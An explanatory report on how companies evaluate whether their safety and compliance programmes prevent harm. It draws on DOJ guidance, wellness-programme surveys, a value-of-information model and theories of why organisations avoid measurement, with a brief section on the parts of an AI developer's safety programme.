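# Independent evaluation of internal corporate safety and compliance programmes

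## What a safety or compliance programme is, and what evaluating one means

An internal safety or compliance programme is a company's standing set of rules, training, checks and reporting channels for preventing a stated kind of harm. Chemical plants use these programmes to prevent injuries and leaks, banks use them to prevent money laundering, and employers of almost any kind use them to prevent harassment. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use them to prevent severe harm from their own systems. Evaluating a programme means finding out whether it prevents the harm. Many organisations never try to do this.

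*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018) traces the modern corporate compliance programme to American corruption scandals of the 1970s and 1980s, when numerous defence firms were found to have defrauded the US government and the industry agreed to police itself through internal policies. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines for federal sentences, gave companies in every industry a reason to do the same. A company that had an "effective compliance program" at the time of an offence could have its fine reduced by much, in some cases by 95 per cent. In later memos, senior Justice Department officials urged prosecutors to consider a company's programme when deciding whether to charge the company.

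That incentive is still in force. Under a policy of March 2026 that covers nearly all corporate criminal cases, the Justice Department declines to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and remedies the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) lists an effective compliance programme among the requirements for remedying the problem. A good deal of money therefore depends on whether a programme counts as "effective", a term whose meaning is not fully settled.

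### From money spent to harm avoided

Suppose a manufacturer sells scanners to public hospitals in a dozen countries, partly through local sales agents who earn a commission. Someone might bribe a hospital official to choose the company's scanner, and the hospital would then overpay or get a worse machine, which would harm patients and taxpayers. To prevent this, the company sets up an anti-bribery programme. It writes rules on gifts and commissions, trains its sales staff, checks the background of every agent and opens a hotline for anonymous reports.

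Soltes gives these programmes three objectives: to prevent misconduct, to detect the misconduct that happens anyway, and to bring the company's conduct into line with the law. Different parts serve different objectives. Training mostly helps prevent misconduct, while a hotline mostly helps detect it and does little to stop a bribe beforehand.

The programme starts with money, say two million dollars a year. The money pays for activity: 3,000 employees take the course, the compliance team vets 200 agents, and operators answer the hotline in eight languages. The activity should change behaviour. When an official tells a saleswoman that a "consulting fee" would speed things up, she should recognise the request for a bribe, refuse it and call the hotline, and a finance clerk should hold back a commission that is twice the usual rate. Changed behaviour should reduce the harm, so that fewer officials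 take bribes and hospitals choose scanners on price and quality.

Any of these links can fail even when the earlier ones hold. The company may spend the money on a generic course that never mentions sales agents. Staff may take an excellent course and not change their behaviour. If employees do stop paying officials, the harm may still be the same because agents start paying them instead.

An activity measure counts what the programme does, such as staff trained or agents vetted. An outcome measure captures the harm or behaviour the programme should change, such as the share of contracts the company won with a bribe, or the share of staff who refuse an improper request and report it. Activity measures are much easier for companies to collect. Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie, who study corporate misconduct, point out in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs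 Work?* that companies are more likely to keep accurate records of training sessions and spending than of violations. Those records show what a company puts into compliance, but little about how its people behave.

### The comparison with what would have happened otherwise

An outcome measure alone is not enough to establish the programme's effect. Suppose the scanner company somehow knew the true number of its contracts that involved a bribe, and that number fell from 40 in the year before the programme to 30 in the year after. The programme prevented nothing if the number would have fallen to 30 anyway, perhaps because two large customer countries switched to sealed electronic bidding that same year.

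The error can run the other way too. Say the number rises from 40 to 50 in a year when the company expands into more corrupt markets, and without the programme it would have reached 70. The company's record has got worse, and yet the programme prevented 20 bribes. In both cases the sum is the same:

effect of the programme = harm that would have occurred without it − harm that occurred with it

That gives 30 − 30 = 0 in the first case and 70 − 50 = 20 in the second. Nobody can observe the first term, so an evaluator has to estimate it from something comparable, such as sales regions that the programme has not yet reached.

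Soltes reports that many people think measuring a whole programme is infeasible for this reason. He proposes testing each part against its own objective, such as whether training prevents misconduct and whether the hotline detects it, which he thinks allows more precise measurement. He also treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, since even a programme set up for show may prevent a little misconduct. An evaluator who accepts this will ask how much harm a programme prevents and whether that is enough, whereas a prosecutor may need a yes or no answer.

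### Three questions about any programme

The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) sets out three questions for federal prosecutors. Is the programme well designed? Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority? Does it work in practice? The department first published the document in 2017, and *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024) dates the latest revision to 23 September 2024.

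Prosecutors assessing a programme's design start with whether the company has identified the misconduct most likely in its line of business and concentrated its effort there. For the scanner company, that means agents and dealings with foreign officials, and prosecutors would mark it down if it vetted its furniture suppliers as strictly as its agents.

Evaluators judge whether people follow the programme largely from records and from how the company treats those who break the rules. Prosecutors may ask whether the company disciplines senior and junior staff equally, or whether it has checked that its sales targets can be met lawfully.

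On the third question, the Department of Justice has prosecutors ask how, and how often, a company measures its programme's success. Elsewhere in the document, the Department also has them ask whether training has affected what employees do and whether the company tests its hotline, for example by tracking a report from start to finish.

A company can honestly answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third. The scanner company's risk assessment names sales agents as the main danger, so the company caps their commissions, checks their backgrounds and puts an anti-bribery clause in every contract. Its people do what the rules require: 98 per cent of staff finish the training, every agent has a complete file, and the compliance team looks into every hotline report within thirty days. Yet the agents still pay officials in cash out of their ordinary commissions. Their backgrounds were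 clean when the company checked them, and no employee sees the payments. Bribes win as many contracts as they would have without the programme.

In hindsight this is a design flaw, but the design matched what a competent reviewer would have recommended, and nobody could have found the flaw by reading the rules or the files. Anyone who judges a design on paper relies on beliefs about which measures prevent bribery, and those beliefs need to be tested separately.

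One incident, or the absence of one, is weak evidence of whether a programme works. The Justice Department tells prosecutors that misconduct does not by itself show that a programme failed, because no programme can stop every crime by every employee. If the programme caught the misconduct in time for the company to correct and report it, prosecutors should treat that as a strong sign that it was working. A year without a known bribe also proves little, because it may mean that nobody paid one or that nobody noticed.

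Prosecutors also look at how misconduct came to light, whether the programme has caught other cases before, and whether the company honestly analysed the causes. These are sensible things to check after an offence, but they do not supply the missing comparison. Soltes observed that the 2017 edition listed questions without indicating what a satisfactory answer would be. The 2024 edition still states that it is neither a checklist nor a formula. A company could answer every question in it well and still not know how many bribes its programme prevents.

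### Kinds of review, and who carries them out

Compliance reviews and effectiveness evaluations are easy to confuse because both can end in a favourable report. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own stated rules. At the scanner company, a reviewer might draw fifty agents at random and look for a complete file on each. An effectiveness evaluation tests whether the programme reduces the harm, compared with what would have happened without it. That requires evidence about bribes, and complete files provide almost none.

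The word "compliance" is also ambiguous. In "compliance programme" it usually means compliance with the law, but in "compliance review" it means compliance with the company's own rules, which may be strict or lax.

Reviews also differ in who does them. In a self-assessment, the people who run a programme judge it. Good and colleagues note that companies can assess themselves with the Justice Department's questions to see how prosecutors might judge them. Internal audit is a unit of company employees that examines other units' work and reports to senior management or the board. Prosecutors ask how this unit decides what to examine, how often it examines high-risk areas, and what management and the board did about its findings.

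An outside evaluator is someone the company does not employ, but in this report an evaluator is independent only if their selection, pay, access and right to publish do not depend on a favourable finding. A consultancy that hopes to win next year's contract is an outside evaluator, yet it may have a strong incentive to report favourably. An outsider can also work within the company's offices and systems, as an embedded evaluator does at an AI company, and remain independent if the terms of the work protect that independence.

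Any of these reviewers can address any of the three questions. A company's own analysts could run a sound effectiveness evaluation, although outsiders would have less reason to believe it. An expensive outside firm may check only paperwork.

### The parts of an AI company's safety programme

An AI developer's programme has the same general build as the scanner company's, with different harms at the end of the chain. A customer might use a system to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. An AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its own by running code or sending messages, might do damage that nobody asked for. The main parts of such a programme are these:

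| Part | What the company does | Harm it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publishes rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a system reaches a threshold | Development or release of a dangerous system with no agreed plan for handling it |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Measures whether a system can, for instance, guide a novice in making a pathogen or find a way into a protected network | Release of a system whose dangers the company has not noticed |
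| Safeguards | Trains the system to refuse dangerous requests, filters what goes in and out, closes abusive accounts | Misuse by customers |
| Monitoring of AI agents used inside the company | Limits what agents may do, records their actions, alerts staff to suspicious ones | Sabotage, data loss or attacks on outside computers by the company's own agents |
| Security | Protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from thieves and from disloyal staff | Use of a stolen system with its safeguards stripped out |
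| Incident reporting | Gives staff and outsiders a channel for reporting failures, investigates them, informs those who need to know | Repetition of a failure, or its spread while people who could act remain unaware |
| Release decision | Names the people who weigh the evidence and can delay or refuse a release | Release under commercial pressure despite signs of danger |

The parts of a programme depend on one another. A threshold in the safety framework is useless if the tests cannot detect when a system has reached it, and good tests achieve little if the people who decide on release never see the results.

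The three questions apply to each part of a programme, such as the monitoring of agents. The design is sound if the monitoring covers every route by which an agent could do damage. People follow it if every team runs its agents under the monitor and someone answers the alerts at any hour. How well it works depends on how many harmful actions it stops that would otherwise have gone through. The number of actions scanned doesn't measure this, because a monitor could scan ten million actions a month and still miss a harmful one that looks like routine maintenance.

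Reviewers can likewise check compliance with a safety framework without testing the framework's effect. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a review in which an independent outsider assesses whether a leading AI company follows its own framework. The reviewer could establish, for example, that staff ran every test the framework requires before a release. The reviewer would need other evidence to judge whether the thresholds are set correctly or the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker.

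US authorities have begun to ask AI companies for evidence about their programmes. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence". The phrase covers ordinary AI, because a September executive order made it the federal government's replacement for that term, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's task force on the subject, urged companies to limit agents' authority, monitor their impact in real time and welcome independent testing.

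Leading AI companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), internal control teams and outside auditors are due by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is due to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. The committee is to assess whether the companies keep to the accord. This is a compliance review, and a company could pass it with controls that do not make its systems any safer.

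## How often organisations evaluate their workplace programmes

Most employers who run a health programme for their staff cannot show that it works, although many believe it does. Much of the evidence concerns wellness programmes, which aim to help staff stop smoking, exercise more, lose weight or cope with stress.

Wellness programmes should be relatively easy to evaluate. Employers commonly keep records of sick days, and many American employers pay for their staff's medical care, whereas the scanner company cannot simply count bribes, because they are secret. But a wellness programme is usually an optional benefit, so an employer who never evaluates one may still evaluate a programme that prevents explosions more carefully.

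### Belief and evaluation in the same questionnaire

In *Workplace Wellness Programs Study* (2013), Mattke, Liu and colleagues asked employers both what they believed about their programme and whether they evaluated it. The researchers worked at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and two US government departments paid for the study, which Congress had required. The team randomly sampled 3,000 employers with at least 50 staff from a commercial business register, and 19 per cent answered.

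Fifty-one per cent of the employers offered a wellness programme. Of these, 61 per cent said it reduced medical costs, 78 per cent that it reduced absence and 80 per cent that it raised productivity. Only 44 per cent said they regularly evaluated the programme, and 2 per cent gave an estimate of its savings.

These totals do not reveal how many of the believers had evaluated anything, but they do set a minimum. Suppose every employer who evaluated also believed that the programme cut medical costs. The 44 per cent would then all fall within the 61 per cent, which leaves:

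believed in lower costs without regular evaluation ≥ 61% − 44% = 17%

At most 56 per cent of employers with a programme believed in lower costs without having evaluated it, because the other 44 per cent did evaluate. The minimum for productivity is higher than for costs, at 80 − 44 = 36 per cent. At least 59 per cent of employers with a programme reported lower medical costs without giving any figure for the saving.

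An employer who reported no regular evaluation may still have evaluated its programme once, some years earlier. The 2 per cent figure could also well be too low, because a personnel manager with half an hour for a questionnaire may leave the savings question blank if finding the answer would take a week. Still, many employers claimed a financial benefit without any regular means of checking it. When Mattke and colleagues compared medical claims themselves, they found slightly lower costs among participants, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

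The team also studied five employers with established programmes, and four of them had not formally evaluated the effect on health-care costs. At the fifth, the health plan compared the company's costs with an industry benchmark and estimated savings of $111 per member in 2009 and $261 in 2010, but managers could not pinpoint where the savings came from. Another of the five gave staff up to three hours of paid exercise time a week and found that every 20 hours of exercise leave was associated with only one hour less of sick leave.

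### From counting participants to measuring results

Other surveys asked employers about measurement in looser or stricter terms, and the loosest wording produced the highest figure. *Employee Wellbeing Research 2019* (Evans, 2019) reported on a survey by the Reward & Employee Benefits Association (REBA), a British body for people who manage staff benefits, and the health insurer AXA PPP healthcare. Of 250 wellbeing, personnel and benefits specialists, 73.9 per cent said their organisation made some effort to measure its wellbeing programme.

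The most common measure in that survey was employee engagement, roughly how committed staff feel to their work, at 56.8 per cent. Participation followed at 47 per cent, absence at 44 per cent and employee satisfaction at 41.5 per cent. Only 18.4 per cent calculated a return on their spending, using the costs of absence and insurance premiums. The 73.9 per cent could therefore include employers that only counted how many people took part.

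The research organisation IBI analysed the Workplace Health in America survey, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run. IBI found that half of US worksites collected data to evaluate whether their programmes succeeded, the business magazine Intelligent CXO reported. Among worksites with a programme, 98.3 per cent collected data on participation and 89.7 per cent collected employee feedback, but only 38.7 per cent tracked absenteeism and 32.8 per cent tracked staff turnover.

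If nearly every worksite with a programme counts participants, it is odd that only half collect data for evaluation. The magazine may have combined percentages calculated from different groups of worksites, or many worksites may count participants without regarding that as evaluation, which would be reasonable.

Buck Consultants, a firm that advises employers on staff benefits, asked about outcomes more directly in a series of global surveys. Its *Working Well* (2009) covered 1,103 organisations in more than 45 countries and found that 22 per cent used financial metrics to check their programme's success. In the United States, where cutting medical costs was the main aim, 42 per cent had measured their programme's effect on the growth of those costs. The next year, 37 per cent of American employers measured their programme's effectiveness, according to the firm's *US businesses spend more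 on wellness programs, but most don't measure results*.

*Staying the Course*, the fifth survey in a series from Buck Consultants, was released in February 2013 and covered more than 1,300 organisations. It found that 36 per cent of them measured specific outcomes, rising to 47 per cent among employers with 20,000 staff or more. The share was much lower in Britain, where the trade magazine Employee Benefits reported that 9 per cent of employers actively monitored and measured specific outcomes of their wellness strategy against its original objectives.

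The Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development (CIPD), the British professional body for personnel managers, asked whether organisations evaluated the impact of their wellbeing spending. In CIPD's *Absence management survey report 2016* (2016), which had 1,091 respondents, 17 per cent of those who invested in wellbeing evaluated its impact, 55 per cent did not, and 28 per cent did not know. The share who evaluated was 23 per cent in 2012, 18 in 2013, 21 in 2014 and 14 in 2015, so it did not improve steadily.

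Among organisations with a formal wellbeing strategy, 29 per cent evaluated its impact, compared with 6 per cent of those that dealt with staff case by case. Size and sector made no significant difference once CIPD took into account whether an organisation had a strategy. Many organisations also lacked the data for an evaluation. Only a third monitored what absence cost them, according to REBA's *2016 CIPD Absence Management Survey* (2016), a summary of the same survey.

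More recently, a speaker at an event described in Business in the Community's *What's next for workforce wellbeing?* said that 68 per cent of organisations do not measure the effectiveness of their wellbeing initiatives. The event also discussed a 2025 report by the recruitment firm Hays. The figure is hard to compare with the older ones without knowing the question asked or the sample.

In the table below, a figure counts as outcome measurement only if its wording mentions outcomes, costs or absence. Figures worded as "evaluates" or "measures effectiveness" appear under "measures something", because respondents could have meant many different things by those terms.

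| Source and year of survey | Who answered | Measures something | Measures outcomes | Compares with a control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buck Consultants, 2009 | 1,103 organisations worldwide | No figure | 22% use financial metrics; 42% of US respondents measured the effect on growth in health-care costs | No figure |
| Buck Consultants, 2010 | US employers within a global survey | 37% | No figure | No figure |
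| Mattke and colleagues, 2012 | US employers with 50 or more staff and a programme | 44% evaluate regularly | 2% gave a savings estimate | No figure |
| Buck Consultants, 2012 | More than 1,300 organisations worldwide | No figure | 36% | No figure |
| Employee Benefits, on Buck's UK results, published 2013 | UK employers, number not stated | No figure | 9%, against original objectives | No figure |
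| CIPD, 2016 | UK organisations that invest in wellbeing | 17% evaluate the impact of spending | No figure | No figure |
| Evans, on REBA's survey, 2019 | 250 specialists | 73.9% | 44% use absence rates; 18.4% calculate a return | No figure |
| Intelligent CXO, on the CDC's survey, year not stated | US worksites | 50% collect data to evaluate | 38.7% of those with a programme track absenteeism | No figure |
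| Business in the Community, year not stated | Not stated | 32% | No figure | No figure |

The last column is empty because none of these figures measures the share of employers who compared staff in the programme with similar staff outside it. That share cannot exceed the share who measure outcomes, and it is probably much smaller. The 2 per cent with a savings estimate may have calculated it by comparing one year's costs with the next.

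The RAND study's cholesterol results show why evaluations need a comparison group. At one of the five employers, all of the more than 100 people who completed a healthy-eating programme improved their cholesterol level. But when Mattke and colleagues matched participants at four employers with similar staff who had not taken part, they found that cholesterol was falling in both groups and that the programme had no significant effect on it.

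### How wording moves the answer

REBA's figure of 73.9 per cent and Buck's of 9 per cent for employers who "measure" their wellness programmes may both be accurate, because the two surveys defined measurement differently. REBA's wording included employers who only looked briefly at their annual staff survey. Buck counted only those that had set objectives from the outset, linked them to specific outcomes and actively checked the outcomes against the objectives. This excluded a firm that tracked sick leave carefully but had never set a target.

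Any single figure for the share of employers who evaluate their programmes depends heavily on what counts as evaluation. Of the 250 people REBA surveyed, 73.9 per cent reported some form of measurement and 18.4 per cent reported a calculated return. Both figures come from the same respondents, so differences in country, year or type of employer cannot explain the gap.

Some of the gap between Buck's 36 per cent worldwide and 9 per cent in Britain may be real. American employers often pay their employees' medical bills and so have a financial reason to monitor them, while most British employees rely on the National Health Service. The summaries also describe the two figures differently, and only the British one mentions original objectives. The published percentages are not enough to separate these two explanations.

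Respondents who do not know pose a smaller problem. Excluding them would raise CIPD's figure from 17 per cent to 24 per cent (17 ÷ (17 + 55) ≈ 0.24). But a respondent who influences personnel policy and does not know of any evaluation may work at an organisation that has never done one.

### Who answers and who pays

None of the surveys has a reliably representative sample of employers. Mattke and colleagues came closest because they chose employers at random, but only 19 per cent responded, compared with the 35 per cent they had planned for. Government agencies and smaller employers were more likely to respond than others. The team could not tell whether having a wellness programme made employers more or less likely to respond.

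Buck's respondents were less typical of employers in general. The insurer Cigna, its wellness subsidiary vielife and the drug company Pfizer helped create and distribute the 2009 questionnaire, and associations for workplace health promotion publicised it. Employers who hear of a survey that way probably care more about wellness than most. Buck's respondents also tend to be very large. The eighth edition of Buck's *Working Well* drew on 252 employers with an average of 23,000 staff each. Large employers were more likely to measure outcomes in Buck's fifth survey, so the share of all employers that do so could be lower than Buck's figures.

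The respondents were mostly personnel and benefits managers, who were responsible for the programmes. Few managers like to report that they never checked whether their own work was effective, so this too would push up the shares of organisations that report evaluating their programmes.

Sponsors had a commercial interest in the findings, because a consultancy that sells measurement services benefits when employers learn how few of them measure. Fraser Smart, who ran Buck's European business, told Employee Benefits that many employers were making "faith-based purchases", which may be true but also served Buck's commercial interests. Another consultancy, Towers Watson, reported that few employers tracked the outcomes of health programmes against targets. COVER's *Employers failing to measure 'commercial value' of health programmes* gives no percentage for that claim, but reports that half of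 the employers did not know whether poor nutrition, obesity, smoking or lack of exercise had affected their staff.

Firms that sell wellness services, by contrast, are tempted to make the benefits look established. In *Health and wellbeing at work*, the latest edition of CIPD's survey, Sinclair and Suff (2025) asked employers to choose the key "opportunities" for employee wellbeing over the coming year. The most common answer, chosen by 54 per cent, was better health and wellbeing. In the foreword, the chief executive of the survey's sponsor, the health-care company Simplyhealth, described the same 54 per cent as believing that investment "delivers measurable returns". But these employers had expressed a hope, and had not been asked to measure anything.

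The RAND team's figure of 44 per cent deserves more weight than the consultancies' figures because the team had public money and nothing to sell. RAND's figure falls roughly in the middle of the range, which suggests that the sponsors' interests did not badly distort the figures overall.

Figures also lose their qualifications when other publications repeat them. In PoliticsHome's *Workplace wellbeing*, the British Safety Council cited CIPD's 17 per cent as the share of "organisations" that evaluate their wellbeing initiatives, without mentioning that the figure covered only those that invest in wellbeing or that 28 per cent did not know. Employee Benefits similarly dropped a restriction from Buck's British results, reporting that 74 per cent of all respondents did not measure because of limited resources. In Personnel Today's *Report finds effects of wellbeing strategies are not being measured*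 (2013), three-quarters of the employers who did not measure gave that reason.

### Where confidence and evaluation can be compared

Testing the claim that employers trust programmes they have not evaluated requires asking the same employers whether they trust their programme and whether they have evaluated it. Only the RAND survey provides both answers directly, and for medical costs its totals show only that the share who trust an unevaluated programme is between 17 and 56 per cent.

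In a separate CIPD survey, a third of public sector respondents said that wellbeing activity had lowered their sickness absence. Comparing this figure with the 17 per cent who evaluated their spending in 2016 does not show that employers claimed benefits without checking, because different people answered the two surveys and the employers who reported lower absence may be the ones who had checked.

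Surveys also differ on how many employers believe their wellness programmes reduce health-care costs. Mattke and colleagues cite a 2012 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation and the Health Research and Educational Trust, in which 52 per cent of employers with a programme believed that it did. RAND's figure was close, at 61 per cent. In Buck's survey of the same year, however, only 23 per cent of American employers reported that their programme had helped to reduce the cost of health benefits.

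In Buck's 2009 survey, 43 per cent of the American employers who had measured their programme's effect on cost growth reported a reduction. Three years later, 61 per cent of the employers in RAND's survey said their programme had reduced costs. The comparison is some indirect evidence of the gap, though the samples differ and Buck's measure concerned the rate at which costs grew, not their level. It gives no reason to think that employers' unexamined beliefs were right.

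Sinclair and Suff's 2025 survey has a better sample than most of its predecessors. YouGov, a polling company, questioned 1,101 managers and personnel specialists from its standing panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to match British employers by size and sector. Sinclair and Suff urge employers to evaluate their wellbeing activity but do not report how many do. They found that half of the organisations rated themselves effective at managing work-related stress, including 24 per cent of those that took no steps to identify or reduce it. Some of these may have had little stress to manage, but the rest were confident without having a programme.

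### Beyond wellness

It is uncertain how far these results apply to safety and compliance. In REBA's survey, 80.6 per cent of employers had metrics for health and safety, more than for any other wellbeing initiative. Many countries legally require employers to record workplace injuries, which gives those employers at least one outcome to count. But having a metric is not the same as evaluating a programme, and the survey does not distinguish firms that counted injuries from those that counted safety briefings.

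Gartner's *Culture of Compliance* reports that only 37 per cent of compliance leaders are confident in their ability to evaluate their programme's effectiveness. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, uses the figure to introduce a guide for measuring compliance culture and gives no date, sample size or survey question for it. The figure differs from RAND's 61 per cent, which refers to employers who were confident about their programmes' results rather than about their ability to assess them. A compliance officer who doubts that ability may or may not trust the programme itself. Most of Gartner's compliance leaders seem to recognise that evaluation is difficult, whereas the RAND survey does not show the same recognition among employers who reported lower medical costs but had no savings figure.

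## Why confident organisations do not measure

An employer who is sure that a programme works has less reason to pay for an evaluation than one who has doubts. This is the simplest explanation, and it does not require bad faith. There may also be less flattering reasons. The people who run the programme may stand to lose from an honest evaluation, customers and regulators may accept the programme's existence as enough, and company lawyers may fear a written finding of failure. Or the company may lack the money and skill to evaluate the programme. Several of these explanations can apply to one company, but they call for different remedies. For example, a cheaper method would help a company that cannot afford an evaluation, but not one that fears the result.

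### What a confident company gains from an evaluation

Suppose a company spends 1 million a year on a safety programme. If the programme works, it saves 3 million a year in accidents and lost production; otherwise it saves nothing. The company believes the programme works with probability p and will keep running it unless it learns something new. Its expected gain is then (3p − 1) million a year.

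Now suppose the company could buy a perfect evaluation, one that is always right and arrives before the company spends the year's money. It would pay for the programme only if the programme works, and would gain p × (3 − 1) = 2p million on average. The evaluation is worth the difference:

value of a perfect evaluation = 2p − (3p − 1) = 1 − p million = (1 − p) × cost of the programme

The evaluation changes the company's decision only when the programme does not work, and then it saves the programme's cost. A company that is 95 per cent sure should therefore pay at most 50,000 for a perfect evaluation, and would sensibly refuse one that costs 100,000. At 50 per cent the same evaluation is worth 500,000. (The formula holds as long as p is above one third, because below that the company would drop the programme without any evaluation.)

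Real evaluations make mistakes, which lowers their value to a confident company even further. Suppose an evaluation gives the right verdict 80 per cent of the time. A company that was 95 per cent sure its programme works should still be about 83 per cent sure (0.19 ÷ 0.23) after a bad verdict. It would continue the programme whatever the verdict, so the evaluation is worth nothing to it. A company that was 50 per cent sure would fall to 20 per cent after a bad verdict and stop the programme, so it should pay up to 200,000 for the same evaluation.

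The calculation so far covers one year and only the company's own money. If the programme would otherwise run unchanged for ten years, a perfect evaluation at the start is worth ten times as much, ignoring interest. Accidents may also injure neighbours whom the company never has to compensate. If learning of a failure would let the company prevent 10 million a year of harm to them, net of prevention costs, the evaluation is worth (1 − p) × 11 million a year to everyone affected.

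| Probability that the programme works | Value to the company, one year | Value to the company, ten years | Value to everyone affected, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,500,000 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 95% | 50,000 | 500,000 | 550,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 |

A company that is 95 per cent confident in its programme and looks one year ahead would turn down an evaluation whose value to everyone affected is more than five times its price. Other organisations could also learn from the result. A contributor to Boston Review argued that aid agencies may leave this benefit out of their calculations and so conclude that an evaluation is not worth doing.

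The calculation also depends on the company's confidence being justified. If only half of all such programmes work, a company that is 95 per cent sure will value the information at 50,000 when it is worth 500,000. Without measuring, it has little chance of discovering its mistake. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Corporate Compliance Programs* describes a belief among corporate leaders that employee wrongdoing will largely disappear once a rigorous programme is in place. Volkswagen and Wells Fargo both had compliance programmes, yet Volkswagen employees installed software to cheat emissions tests and Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers had not authorised.

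There is little direct evidence that confidence discourages measurement. It would count against this explanation if confident and doubtful employers evaluated equally often, but the RAND totals do not separate the two groups. The explanation also implies that organisations should evaluate expensive programmes more often than cheap ones. Buck's fifth survey is consistent with this, since the largest employers measured outcomes more often than the average respondent, but more than half of them had not measured any. If an employer with 20,000 staff spends $100 on each, its programme costs $2 million a year, and a perfect evaluation is worth $500,000 over five years even if the employer is 95 per cent confident that the programme works. Such an employer would have to be extraordinarily sure, or very short-sighted, for confidence alone to explain why it does not evaluate.

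### Advocates who could lose from a true answer

The people who decide whether to evaluate a programme often depend on it for their budget. In *It pays to be ignorant* (2002), the economist Lant Pritchett built a model of public spending on this observation to try to explain why rigorous evaluations of public policy are so scarce. In his model, "advocates" promote a particular cause or solution much as entrepreneurs promote a product. A credible estimate of what their programme achieves may make it harder for them to win money for it, so they invest too little in evaluation.

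The blog Pie and Policy (2009) summarises the model. An advocate wants as much funding as possible and has to win over three groups. Core supporters ask for little proof, because they are altruistic or have a personal stake such as a supply contract. The general public, which pays, wants more benefit for its money. Hard-headed economists accept only randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the programme. The advocate can spend her limited money on such a trial, or run a small pilot project and publicise it.

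To see why she might avoid the trial, suppose she privately rates her programme's effect at 40 on a scale of 0 to 100. Core supporters will back anything above 10, the public wants at least 50, and the economists want at least 70, proven by a trial. A trial that reports 40 would keep the core supporters but lose the public and fail to win the economists. A well-publicised pilot might persuade the public that the effect is 60. If she believed the true effect was 80, however, a trial would be the better choice because it could win all three groups. *Pie and Policy* gives vaccination and Mexico's anti-poverty programme PROGRESA as examples of programmes good enough to make a trial worthwhile.

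Where the public is not very altruistic, it demands so much that almost no programme would satisfy it if rigorously tested, so nearly every advocate does better with publicity than with a rigorous test. Advocates of different causes may also tacitly agree to keep unfavourable results quiet, because anyone who leaks a rival's bad result can expect the same treatment later.

The model explains why doubters do not ask for a trial more easily than why believers do not, since an advocate who really expects an effect of 80 should want one. But a confident advocate may already have all the support she needs. A safety director who has a full budget and is 95 per cent sure of a good result would still lose on average by agreeing to an evaluation, because a good result would add nothing to her budget and a bad one could end it. Programmes that everybody already supports may therefore be among the least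 likely to be evaluated.

Aid projects provide some evidence of this thinking. Ghana applied to join the pilot phase of the Affordable Medicines Facility–malaria, an international scheme to subsidise malaria drugs. The World Economic Forum's *2 key factors to consider in development programmes* (2015) reports that Ghanaian officials and others involved were nervous about who would be blamed if the pilot went badly, and some resisted the application. Many of them thought the pilot should have tested how to continue the scheme, not whether to. The *Boston Review* contributor observed that staff at aid agencies and education ministries are rewarded for getting programmes running, and that for a long time the main signs of good performance were the number of projects launched and the money spent.

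In *It's All About MeE*, Pritchett, Samji and Hammer (2012) noted that organisations carrying out projects tend to see an impact evaluation only as an outside threat to their funding. To make evaluation less threatening, they suggested that such organisations run several versions of a project at once and compare them using data they already collect. Each version serves as a comparison for the others, which greatly reduces the extra cost. The scanner company could try two anti-bribery courses in different regions, and no department would close because one course did better. This approach can identify the better course, but it can't show that either is better than no course.

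A company pays for its own programme and would keep the money saved by ending a useless one, so its board has more reason to insist on knowing whether the programme works than a taxpayer funding an aid agency does. That reason is weaker where the harm falls on outsiders. The growth of randomised trials since 2002 is consistent with Pritchett's model, in which advocates should evaluate more when funders are under pressure to show rigorous evidence. Pritchett and colleagues report that this pressure grew over the same period. A sharper test of the model would be to guarantee a department's budget whatever an evaluation found. If its managers still refused to be evaluated, fear for their funding could not be the reason.

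### Structures that outsiders accept without inspection

Organisations can fail to evaluate their programmes even when nobody fears a bad result. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them to, whether or not the structures help with the work. An organisation with the expected departments, job titles and procedures looks properly run, which makes it easier to attract money, staff and official approval.

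The structures that organisations are expected to have may suit their daily work badly. Organisations cope through decoupling, which means that they keep the formal rules while staff work differently in practice. Managers and outsiders then rely on what Meyer and Rowan called a logic of confidence and good faith. They assume, more as a courtesy between colleagues than as a belief about results, that people in the right posts are doing the right things. They avoid looking closely because an inspection would expose the gap between rules and practice and damage the organisation's standing. Meyer and Rowan observed that hospitals tended to ignore information on cure rates and that schools played down measures of achievement.

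Compliance departments seem to fit the description well. Hui Chen, who advised US prosecutors on companies' compliance programmes from 2015 to 2017, recounts her experience in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (Chen and Soltes, 2018). Companies routinely brought her large binders of policies and counted their financial controls, but offered no evidence that they had tested any of them. Nor did they track how many breaches had occurred. Some described a long-standing hotline without knowing how often employees used it.

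The hotline example helps to distinguish decoupling from thrift, which are otherwise hard to tell apart because both leave a company with plenty of programme documents and no evaluation results. Counting calls costs very little, so a company that was only saving money on evaluation would still check the count, while one that mainly wants to be seen to have a hotline has no use for it. However, the companies Chen saw were already under investigation, and their habits may have been worse than average.

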